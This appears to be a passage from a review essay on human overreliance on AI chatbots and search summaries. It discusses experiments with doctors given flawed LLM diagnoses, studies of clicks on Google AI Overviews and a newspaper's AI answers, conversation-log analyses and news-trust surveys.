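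Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people agree more often whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it then narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If warmth raises agreement equally in both cases, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may not change at all. The warm group also did not give clearly fewer right answers when the chatbot was wrong.

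Only seven participants mentioned tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Participants also found the neutral version fairly warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm version. A larger difference in tone might have a larger effect, or might put people off.

### When checking doesn't help

In the experiment on warmth, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. An earlier and much smaller study, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), found something similar. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler gave 22 people in Germany a screen with web search on one side and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 on the other. The participants thought aloud as they looked for answers to four health questions. Across the 88 searches, the correlation between checking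 and getting the right answer was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This result does not rule out a benefit from checking. With 88 searches, the data are compatible with a correlation from about −0.2 to 0.2. People also tended to use both tools on the questions they knew least about, and they checked most when they used both, so the difficulty of those questions may have hidden some benefit of checking. The study also counted noticing which organisation ran a website, and comparing a claim with what one already believed, as checking. In the 17 searches that relied on the chatbot alone, people checked only once. That person asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and reached the right answer.

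The individual questions are more revealing than the correlation.

| Question and correct answer | Right before searching | Right afterwards | Confidence before and after (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do dental sealants prevent decay? Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 → 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 → 5.0 |
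| Does traction help low back pain? No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 → 5.5 |

After searching, most people answered yes to every question, including the two for which the medical evidence suggested the answer was no. They were also far more confident. Web pages about a treatment often explain how it is supposed to work, and a reader can become convinced that it works without seeing evidence of whether it does. The false-news experiments had similar results.

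Checking an answer against a second source is useful only if that source is unlikely to share the first one's mistake. Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that were common in search results. Some web pages, for example, name Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, although bottlenose dolphins did so in an earlier study. Wikipedia made the same mistake as the chatbot in ranking Venezuela above Colombia for the number of plant species. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first and mostly accepted an answer when sources agreed, so a single page that repeated the chatbot's answer could be enough to convince them.

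Checking a chatbot's answer against a second source helps less when the two sources make the same errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong, and a second source also gets 10 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and both be wrong on one of those, so an answer they agree on has roughly a 1% chance of being wrong. If the second source repeats six of the chatbot's ten errors, they will agree on 92 questions and both be wrong on six. An answer they agree on then has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, not much lower than the chatbot's own 10% error rate. The reader will probably feel equally reassured in both cases.

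Another chatbot may well be a source of the second kind, because it may have learned from the same texts and may find the same pages when it searches. Yazan and colleagues nevertheless recommend consulting other AI sources, since participants who opened more of them were more accurate. In their analysis, however, this link was clear only when the first chatbot was right, and a check is most needed when it is wrong. Participants were also no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI sources than they usually did, so people who consult several chatbots may simply be better at such questions.

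Asking the same chatbot again seems an even weaker check, but it can sometimes help. In the 2026 experiment, people did slightly better on questions for which they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. A follow-up can draw out a detail that the first reply skipped, or lead to a new web search. In the first car experiment, however, the researchers had set the tool to give the same reply to identical queries, so people could learn nothing new by repeating a question word for word.

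Some people use chatbots to check claims. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which participants judged claims with the help of either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong. An average over many claims can hide this problem. Yazan and colleagues also cite two comparisons from 2025 in which search engines and chatbots had similar overall scores, which can hide the same problem.

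### How much people learn

Searching may have a benefit that these tests of right and wrong answers miss, because someone who reads several pages to settle one question also learns other things. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, that compared learning from a language model's summary with learning from an ordinary web search. People who used a language model gained shallower knowledge, even when the core facts in both sets of results were the same.

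Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated it. The raters found advice written after using a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice written after a web search, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

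Adding links to the summary didn't solve the problem. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to look further. Wikipedia readers likewise opened fewer references in longer articles.

The participants had little reason to make the effort. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that their payment didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a personal stake in the topic might behave differently. Shallow knowledge is also enough for many purposes, such as choosing a plug adapter for a trip to Brazil, which doesn't require understanding the country's electrical standards.

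It would matter more if it made people worse at judging the next answer. Someone who learns about car engines only from summaries might stay a novice longer and, like the novices in the encyclopedia experiment, miss errors that experts catch. This is a conjecture, and the little evidence on learning from conversation is inconclusive. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, a study with 20 participants, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) found that people had richer exchanges with a language model than with a search engine but didn't learn more overall.

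## Experiments in which a language model gives wrong advice

Most people in the experiments that compared chatbots with search engines knew little about the questions they were answering. Doctors can judge a language model's advice against years of training, but wrong advice from simpler aids misled them too. Fluent text might mislead them more, because a confident paragraph can sound better founded than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

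To study how people respond to wrong advice, researchers often alter some of a model's answers, then compare people who receive the altered answers with people who get correct advice or none. If every participant gets advice, as in the mammography study, researchers can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

### Doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference material. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate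 errors in three of the cases.

Three other physicians, who didn't know who had received which advice, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice containing the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

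These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss occurred in the other three, it was about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether the errors made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Twenty hours of training doesn't remove the problem. It may reduce it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

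### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that made it possible to estimate what doctors would have done without the wrong advice. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only 140 of the consultations. The researchers planted no errors because the cases were hard enough for the assistant to make mistakes on its own.

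The table shows how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's. The figures for right suggestions follow from the published counts.

| | Doctor saw the suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Suggestion was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the same mistake as the model more than half the time, but doctors who never saw one still made it 40% of the time (last column), since a case that misleads a model often misleads a doctor too. The difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of deference than the raw rate, though it could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 37).

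Seeing a suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by 16 to 18 percentage points whether it was right or wrong, so their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones hardly changed. They did better with the assistant mainly because it was right more often than wrong. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations where they saw suggestions and 62.3% of those where they didn't.

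In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points better without the assistant. This may not mean much, because the researchers defined a case as easy if the unassisted doctors had done well on it, which biases the comparison in their favor. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Since the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, the study can't show how often they would have checked the assistant's advice.

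### Adding the model's reasoning

People in the maze experiments overrelied less when checking was easier, so a model that shows its reasoning might help doctors catch its mistakes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing a list of the ten most likely diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. With the list, the less experienced doctors improved until their scores no longer differed clearly from the specialists', but reading the reasoning added no clear benefit.

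The benefit disappeared when the list left out the right disease, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response. The odds that a doctor's answer failed to improve were about 46 times higher with these lists, and reading the reasoning didn't help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868.

This result is also less alarming than it sounds, because "failed to improve" covers both doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis and doctors who sensibly ignored a useless list. A list without the right answer is unlikely to improve anyone's diagnosis, so the odds of failing to improve would be high even if no doctor had deferred to it. Doctors rated the biased responses as less useful, but only after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis.

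*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did measure how often doctors followed wrong advice. 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no advice. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its own errors, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

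| Format | Accuracy compared with no advice (points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist chose its first diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain is statistically significant.

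Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct a model's errors. However, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses rejected it less often, perhaps because the list looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189.

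GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis), which may explain part of the gain. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though it still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw an AI recommendation before making their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when the model's explanation came first. Yu's participants had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the list, so they may have deferred less than doctors who open a chatbot straight away.

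### What people do with planted errors

These studies compared final diagnoses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also recorded what people did while working on their tasks. They gave 77 participants recruited from two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4 and three kinds of task: ranking the items they would need to survive on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, put 11 errors into its summary and 20 into its travel advice, and had instructions to defend all of these errors if challenged.

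A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy and paste. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had overrelied unusually much or little. Five patterns emerged:

- In the trip task, people with high overreliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
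- People with low overreliance often read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items on their own, while people with high overreliance went back to it for each item.
- When summarising, people with low overreliance edited specific passages. The others scrolled around and pasted long blocks.
- Some people with high overreliance hesitated before questioning the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

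The scoring partly explains the copying pattern. For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of all planted errors that ended up in a participant's answer. Someone who pasted five paragraphs would therefore score worse than someone who wrote three lines, even if neither had noticed any errors. The last pattern comes from only nine people, who used a chatbot instructed not to back down. Ordinary chatbots often change their answers when challenged, sometimes even when the original answer was right.

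### After people see the errors

Participants in Liu's study had to find the errors themselves, but in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) pointed out the errors to participants. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

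Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought that chance was worth, so the bids measure their reliance on the tool with money at stake.

Participants relied on the tool less when it made more errors, bidding an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more. Those errors did lower participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more, but only people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid clearly less after them, and only when there were five.

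The fifth prediction is that people's trust will fall sharply when they notice an error. The benchmark is Laplace's rule, under which the chance of another success is 83% after one error in ten attempts and 50% after five errors, a drop of 33 points. Participants' bids fell by 6 cents out of a possible 50, or 12 points. This is a smaller reaction than the rule implies, which counts against the prediction.

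The experiment isn't conclusive, though, because every participant saw at least one error. The first mistake after a perfect record may reduce trust the most, and that effect couldn't be measured here. Participants also had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams. Any doubts about their ability to do so would help explain why they bid only 27 cents on a tool that had succeeded nine times out of ten.

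### A chatbot in two busy hospitals

Doctors who judge written cases know that no patient will get the wrong treatment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 real patients or their carers and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot before their appointment, some with help from staff. The chatbot, which ran on a small OpenAI model, asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the report. Their consultations were 28.7% shorter with patients who had used the chatbot without help than with patients who hadn't used it.

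Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's assessment. They took a random sample of 876 consultation notes and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to tell which patients had used the chatbot. If specialists had been copying from the reports, the two sets of notes should have differed recognisably. The classifier did not do significantly better than chance (p = 0.81). They also found no significant differences when they separately compared the recorded history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments.

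Doctors might be less likely to follow wrong advice in a clinic, because a specialist there can examine the patient and ask about anything that doesn't fit, whereas a doctor with a written case has only the text and the model's opinion of it. A mistake there can also hurt a patient. But these consultations lasted three or four minutes, while the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and haste may encourage people to accept the advice they are given.

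The analysis of the notes could easily have missed deference. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. If a specialist accepted the suggested diagnosis and wrote it down in the usual way, a classifier would have little to detect. The notes also covered 24 specialties, so ordinary differences between patients would hide a wrong suggestion adopted once in every 30 or 40 consultations.

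Another of the trial's results is compatible with a good deal of deference. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the sampled cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank, so the two agreed in more than 90% of the cases that could be compared. Either the chatbot was usually right or the specialists usually followed it. To tell which, the researchers would have needed the chatbot's hidden diagnoses for the other patients, as in the Madrid study, but those patients never used it.

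Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The trial is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it provides little evidence about overreliance because the analysis didn't separate out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### Planted errors and real ones

Experiments with planted errors also can't show how much harm wrong advice does in practice, because that depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, it was wrong in half of the cases. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on that case by 28 points, as estimated above, an error rate of 50% lowers the average score by 14 points and a rate of 5% lowers it by 1.4. The loss per error may be larger when errors are rare, since people tend to check less when an aid is nearly always right.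 But even if it rose to 40 points, a 5% error rate would lower the average by only 2.

Planted errors may also occur in different cases from real ones. A model's own mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, where doctors struggle too. In the hospital records that Yu and colleagues studied, models did better on the patients whom the admitting doctors had diagnosed well. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where it does more damage because the doctor would have got the case right alone. A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one if it contradicts the patient's symptoms, or harder if the researcher has told the model to argue for it.

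The models in these experiments, mostly versions of GPT-4, are well behind current ones, which make fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain may be harder for a doctor to catch. Researchers also need more consultations to collect enough of them. The Madrid study got 51 wrong suggestions from 140 consultations, but it would have needed about 2,550 consultations to get that many from an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time.

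## What people do with AI answers in everyday use

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far worked on tasks that researchers had set. In everyday use, people ask their own questions, and nobody pays them for a right answer. Browsing records, conversation logs and surveys cover this use, though they seldom show which answers were wrong.

### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. These people made 91,121 visits to Google's results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

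| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The first of the six predictions was that few people would open cited pages. It would have been wrong if people had opened them for one answer in ten. The actual rate was far lower, though still about three times the rate at which Wikipedia readers click references.

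The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after some of the searches, so a link that someone clicked in March could have vanished. They also counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and on a phone Google may show no sources until the user taps for more. The figure could also be too high, because when a page appeared both in the Overview and in the ordinary results, the researchers can't tell from its address alone which link the person clicked.

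The table doesn't prove that Overviews reduce clicks, because Google doesn't show them at random. They appear more often for longer searches, for questions, and for searches that contain both a noun and a verb. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may leave as soon as they see a number, wherever it appears on the page, while someone who types a bank's name wants to visit its website. People might have clicked less after searches like the egg question even if Google had never introduced Overviews.

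Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features and for each person's habits, and the differences in clicks and ended sessions remained. But two searches of the same length and grammar can have quite different purposes, and this kind of adjustment can't account for that. The researchers make no causal claim.

### Removing the Overviews

An experiment avoids this problem by randomizing who sees AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

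| | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, when Google offered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, when it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, when Google offered an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, when it did not | 50% | 47% |

These are "organic" clicks, which lead to outside websites and exclude advertisements. The Overviews reduced them by 38%. The count includes links anywhere on the results page, so clicks on the Overviews' citations did not make up for the loss. The second and fourth rows are a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved much alike there.

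In the same data, a comparison like the one in the browsing panel would have only slightly overstated the effect of Overviews. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview got 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one, compared with 0.23 fewer in the randomised comparison. The type of search therefore explained very little of the difference in this sample, which makes it more likely that Overviews also caused most of the gap in the panel.

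The two studies disagree more about how often people click at all. Without an Overview, about half of the searches in the experiment led to at least one click, compared with 15% of page visits in the panel. The panel figure is probably lower partly because that study looked only at the next page a person visited and compared it with results collected later. The experiment also covered only desktop computers and excluded people who seldom browsed. If the panel study missed two clicks out of three, people would have opened cited sources on about 3% of visits instead of 1%, which is still well below 10%.

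The Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, as more than 80% of them were. In that position, people clicked 0.32 times per search with the Overview and 0.60 times without it. When the Overview appeared lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. This fits the second prediction, that people take the first answer they see, but Google chose the positions, and it may place an Overview lower on searches where people want a particular website. The experiment also didn't test whether there was a better answer further down the page.

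After two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving people's experience. The ratings support this, but they are a coarse measure. Over 95% of each group either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. An Overview that saved ten seconds per search could be worth having even if it changed nobody's rating. Agarwal and Sen have not yet reported how long people spent on the pages they opened.

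People who click less aren't necessarily checking less, either. If the traveller from the earlier example sees no Overview and opens a blog about Brazilian sockets, the blog is their first source, so they aren't using it to check another. With the Overview, they still have one source. The differences are who wrote it and whether a second opinion is already on the screen.

The experiment also bears on the sixth prediction, that people will voice distrust of AI answers in general but accept particular ones. Before it began, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. Overviews reduced clicks per search by 0.19 among those who gave a rating below 4 and by 0.27 among those who gave 4 or 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Less trusting people therefore also used the Overview in place of other pages, much as the prediction says, though some may have read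 it, disbelieved it and given up. Comfort with AI tools made a clearer difference, with reductions of 0.15 for less comfortable people and 0.28 for the others.

For a third group of 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page, which runs on its Gemini models. These people made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for all searches in the group that saw Google as usual. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Many people in this group left the study or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction at only about 3 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because those who stayed were probably the people who minded AI Mode least.

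### Searching a newspaper's archive

Readers of *The Washington Post* opened cited sources far more often. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment that the newspaper ran on its website in October and November 2024. It included 37,561 readers who had searched the newspaper's archive. Of these, 10,922 saw an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles, with the usual search results below it. The rest saw only the usual results.

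| What readers did right after a search | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in an AI answer | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Taken literally, the 14.3% rate refutes the first prediction, because it is more than one search in ten and the readers were using the site in the ordinary way. It is also about 14 times the rate in the Google panel. Part of that gap is unrelated to AI, because people who search a newspaper's archive usually want an article. Without AI answers, *Post* readers opened an article after 52.9% of searches, while people in the panel opened an ordinary result on 15% of pages without an Overview. *Post* readers were therefore about three and a half times as likely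 to open a result. If that were the only difference, they would have opened a cited source after about 3.5% of searches. The actual rate was about four times that.

The counting method probably explains some of the rest. Lee and colleagues counted an article as a cited source if any AI answer in the same session had cited it, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary list underneath. The answers and the list drew on the same archive and search system, so many articles must have appeared in both. The 14.3% therefore probably overstates how often readers clicked the citations themselves.

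The links were also more inviting because every one led to the site the reader had already chosen, whereas a link in an AI Overview may lead to an unfamiliar publisher. But if readers clicked because they like the *Post*'s journalism, the clicks are weak evidence of whether they doubted the summary. Lee and colleagues note that a reader may open an article for more detail, to verify the answer or to fill a gap in it, and the records don't show which motive a reader had. The first prediction excluded clicks by people who only want to reach a shop or an official website, and a click by someone who wants to read a news story is similar. The experiment does show that people will use citations that lead to something they already want.

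Even on the *Post*'s site, the AI answers replaced some reading. Readers opened an article of either kind immediately after 46.4% of searches with AI answers, about 12% less often than without them. But they also searched 29% more and opened slightly more articles per person (1.84 compared with 1.75). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, by contrast, Overviews didn't change how often people searched. The extra searches on the *Post*'s site could mean that the answers made readers curious or that they left readers' questions unanswered.

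The evidence from the *Post* is somewhat weaker than that from a fully documented experiment. The newspaper assigned readers to groups without disclosing its procedure, the share who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the main results on how much people read and searched. The differences are also much too small to explain the 21-percentage-point fall in clicks on ordinary results.

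### Questions and objections in conversations

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can also reply to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how often people do this. They used two public collections of conversations from 2023 to 2025. One contained conversations that users had shared through links, and the other came from people who had agreed to let researchers keep their chats. ChatGPT was the main chatbot, but the collections also included Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, a search tool that writes answers with cited sources.

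A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read each answer and the user's next message. It identified 368,644 cases in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. In 28.7% of them, the user either asked for support ("What is your source?", "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

That rate is much higher than one might expect from the click records, but it leaves out every answer that got no reply, and most conversations end with such an answer. If each of the 98,007 conversations in the data had ended with one more checkable answer, and the user had left without replying, the rate would fall to about 23%. People who share their conversations may also have more interesting or argumentative ones than most users do.

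The labels add further uncertainty. One person who reviewed a sample agreed with about 90% of the cases the model labelled as requests for support or disputes, but with only 81% of those it labelled as acceptance. So some of the apparent acceptance may have been doubt that the model missed.

The record also omits anything outside the conversation. If a user looks up an answer on another site and finds that it was right, their next message will probably just continue the conversation, so the exchange counts as acceptance. If the other site contradicts the chatbot, the user may dispute the answer. Outside checks are therefore most likely to show up when they reveal a problem, and even then the record doesn't show that the user checked.

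The text of the answers often gave users little to inspect. Software flagged 31.9% of the answers as invoking an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but a reviewer who checked about 20 of these found that only two-thirds did so, which would lower the figure to around 21%. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, but this is a poor guide to what users saw, because the saved conversations often lack the source panels that appeared on the screen. Even Perplexity's answers contained a written address only 0.5% of the time.

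Still, invoking an authority and linking to a source were almost unrelated in these records. Mistaking an invoked authority for a linked source can have serious consequences. In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented.

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%). Technical answers are often easy to check, since someone who runs a chatbot's code sees at once if it fails. A traveller who asks about a socket doesn't find out that the answer was wrong until they try to use the plug.

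These conversations also offer a weak test of the fifth prediction, that trust falls sharply when people notice an error. Users who had just disputed an answer disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% of those who had just accepted one. Most of this difference exists because some conversations contain more disputes throughout. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about 18 percentage points of the difference remained. Only about six points depend on what the user did just before, which suggests little loss of trust, although people who lost trust entirely may have ended the conversation, in which case the data would not show it.

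In 2023, Dabran-Zivan and colleagues observed 30 adults using Bing-Chat. Almost none of them challenged the chatbot or asked it for evidence, according to a summary of the study in *Who says that's true?* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari).

Differences in measurement, task and interface help reconcile the two findings. Biswas and Lin's measure includes anyone who corrected a detail or complained that some code didn't work, whereas the 2023 participants were researching health and environmental questions and had little to correct. Bing-Chat also displayed its sources, so participants could click on them instead of asking the chatbot, and half of them did.

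People sometimes ask follow-up questions to confirm their views rather than to test an answer. Sixteen of the 30 participants looked for information that supported what they already believed, on both Google and Bing-Chat. One man was already convinced that people should use only reusable utensils. He searched Google for the disadvantages of disposable bamboo ones, later asked Bing-Chat the same question, and didn't change his opinion.

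### Who trusts AI answers

Surveys can measure private doubts that logs don't record. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, published a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. For news from search engines, the figure is 32%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

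The 20% figure mostly reflects the views of people who don't get news from chatbots. Only 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Weighting those two figures by the 10% who used chatbots for news and the 90% who didn't gives an average of about 20%.

These numbers make the survey weak evidence for the sixth prediction. By the same arithmetic, about 22% of those who trust chatbots for news use them for it, compared with 7% of everyone else. Trust and use are correlated here, as they were in the 2025 survey of American ChatGPT users, so the survey doesn't show that people distrust chatbots but use them anyway. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use.

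More than half of the people who used chatbots for news did not say they trusted the news they got from them. They may have wanted a quick summary rather than a reliable one. When asked why they use chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said it was faster than other ways. A survey of this kind can't show how many of the answers they accepted.

### How many people say they open the sources

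The press has reported two very different figures from the Reuters Institute's survey for the share of people who always or often click from a chatbot to the original source. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported 4%, under a heading that almost nobody clicks through. GIJN reported 42%.

The 4% and 42% figures are both correct, but they are shares of different groups. The 4% is a share of everyone who answered the question in 27 markets, including the 91% who don't use chatbots for news and so had nothing to click. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, makes clear that the 42% is a share of only those who do. The chapter's numbers are consistent with this, since 4% is about 44% of the 9% who use chatbots for news, which matches 42% after allowing for rounding.

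South Korea provides a second check. There, 8% of all respondents said they always or often click through. The Reuters Institute podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026) reports that 14% of South Koreans use chatbots for news. Dividing 8% by 14% gives 57%, close to the 56% that Press Gazette reports for South Korean users.

Far more people get news from search engines and social media than from chatbots. The Reuters Institute attributes the large gap between the 4% for chatbots and the equivalent figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) to this difference in use. The gap is therefore not evidence that chatbot users seldom open sources.

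People who click through from chatbots also give somewhat different reasons. About 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of those who click through from search engines and 60% from social media. According to The Decoder, 44% said they wanted to verify the facts and 43% to check the source, which is well above the shares for search engines and social media but still less than half. Some users use chatbots for this checking, with 33% saying they ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

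### Why reported and recorded checking differ

If "often" means for at least half of answers, and everyone asks the same number of questions, then the 42% of users who open a source "always or often" do so for at least 21% of all answers. The figure in the Google panel was 1%.

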